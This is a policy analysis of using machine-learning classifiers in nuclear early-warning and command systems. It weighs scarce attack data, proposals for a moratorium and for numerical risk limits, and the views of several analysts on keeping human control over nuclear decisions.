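The assessor refuses to approve the model for attack assessment. It recognised 99.9 per cent of simulated attacks, which shows that it usually agrees with the simulator. There are no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so the upper limit on the share it would miss is 100 per cent, and more simulated attacks would not change the refusal. The model raised no false alarms on 600 test launches, which is consistent with up to 30 false alarms a year, or 300 if launches in the same campaign are nearly identical. It also raised two false alarms on 12 conventional salvoes, so the test launches are not a reliable guide to its performance in wartime. The assessor approves parallel operation for two years, during which duty crews must not see the verdicts and the builders must not retrain the model. Analysts must report every false alarm and count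 those caused by conventional salvoes separately. The builders may apply separately to use the model for counting launches, which they can test on recorded salvoes.

A perfect result on the 12 salvoes would have improved the second paragraph of the finding but left the first unchanged.

### The case for a moratorium and the existing rules

Saltini wants all nine nuclear-armed states to keep neural networks out of critical nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until the technology is fully explainable and its technical limitations are solved. One of her reasons is that real data are scarce, so builders would have to rely largely on synthetic data. This is a strong argument against using a classifier for attack assessment, but a weaker one against using it for launch detection, where thousands of recordings exist. Explainability would not solve the data problem, because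 engineers could understand every step of a model and still not know whether its criteria for identifying an attack were correct.

The strongest reply to Saltini is that existing rule-based warning systems also lack attack data. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. They apply this point to rules as well as machine learning, because the analysts who write the rules may not know the right indicators. Rule-based systems have also caused serious false alarms.

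The reply is right about rules that depend on an enemy's behaviour. An officer who assumes that no enemy would attack with only five missiles has no better evidence than a neural network that has learned the same pattern. But calculating that a missile will land in Canada does not require having seen an attack. The existing system also has decades of operational experience with benign events, which a new model lacks. An assessor who refuses a classifier for lack of attack data should also ask what the existing rules assume about the enemy.

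The statement about "zero actual data" refers to signs that appear before a launch, when physics is of little help. It applies less strongly to missiles already in flight. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to retaliate. They also see possible benefits from machine learning, such as fewer false alarms and reassurance that an adversary is not preparing to attack, but in 2019 they judged it too immature for high-risk nuclear tasks without human control. Models have improved greatly since then, but there are still no recorded attacks to train them on.

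### A numerical limit on risk

In the later *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) instead suggest that states agree on a maximum risk of accidental nuclear launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year, whatever technology they use. The idea comes from civil nuclear power, where by 1986 the American regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

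To check whether a system meets the limit, analysts would draw an event tree. They start with a fault, such as a false attack report, and multiply its frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose a model produces one false attack report every ten years, and a backup system and the crew each fail to correct it one time in 100. The risk of a false report getting past both is then 1 in 100,000 a year. Even if every report that got past the safeguards led to a launch, a third safeguard that failed one time in 100 would bring the risk down to the limit.

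The calculation works only if the safeguards fail independently. If the crew accepts everything that the backup system lets through, it provides no protection and the risk is 100 times higher. The limit also covers only accidental launches, so a warning system that missed every attack could still meet it. Saltini and Pan accept that quantifying these risks with confidence may prove impossible, but they think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

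### Those who expect large benefits

Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, takes nearly the opposite view from Saltini's original one. In the ChinaTalk podcast interview *Nukes and AI*, he calls the idea of "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" for early warning and detection, but wants to reserve the initial decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, adds that saving even a few minutes could matter to a president facing that decision.

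For detection, the available data support McGuire's optimism, although he gives no measurements. The best objection is that protecting only the president's decision leaves too much to the machine. Lin imagines an automated chain from the sensors to a high-confidence recommendation. The president would still make the decision, but would have only the information the AI supplied. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI across the nuclear command system may give leaders "false confidence" in their information.

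The same objection applies to AI Frontiers' commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), which argues that no political leader would let an AI decide on nuclear war, partly because there are no training data for fighting one. Even if that is right, a leader could still make the decision based on a false warning from a classifier.

### The views in the 2026 roundtable report

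Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous. The report's policy options include separate tests for each nuclear use of AI, covering false alarms, deliberate manipulation and the performance of people and AI together. It lists anomaly detection among the lower-risk applications, which is reasonable if an analyst examines each flag, but much less so if the flag goes straight to the people assessing an attack. The report also notes that using AI to combine early-warning data could increase the risk of accidental error.

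Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT, is more optimistic. In a paper written for the meeting, he argues that AI could assess possible attacks faster by combining sensor data with records of earlier launches. He considers the risk of a false alarm from AI "likely modest" compared with the risk from the existing semi-automated process.

Long gives no figures, and the records he mentions contain no nuclear attacks. But a nuclear command could test his claim about false alarms by running a model alongside the existing process for several years and comparing the results. It could not compare missed attacks this way, because neither the model nor the existing process has ever been used during a nuclear attack.
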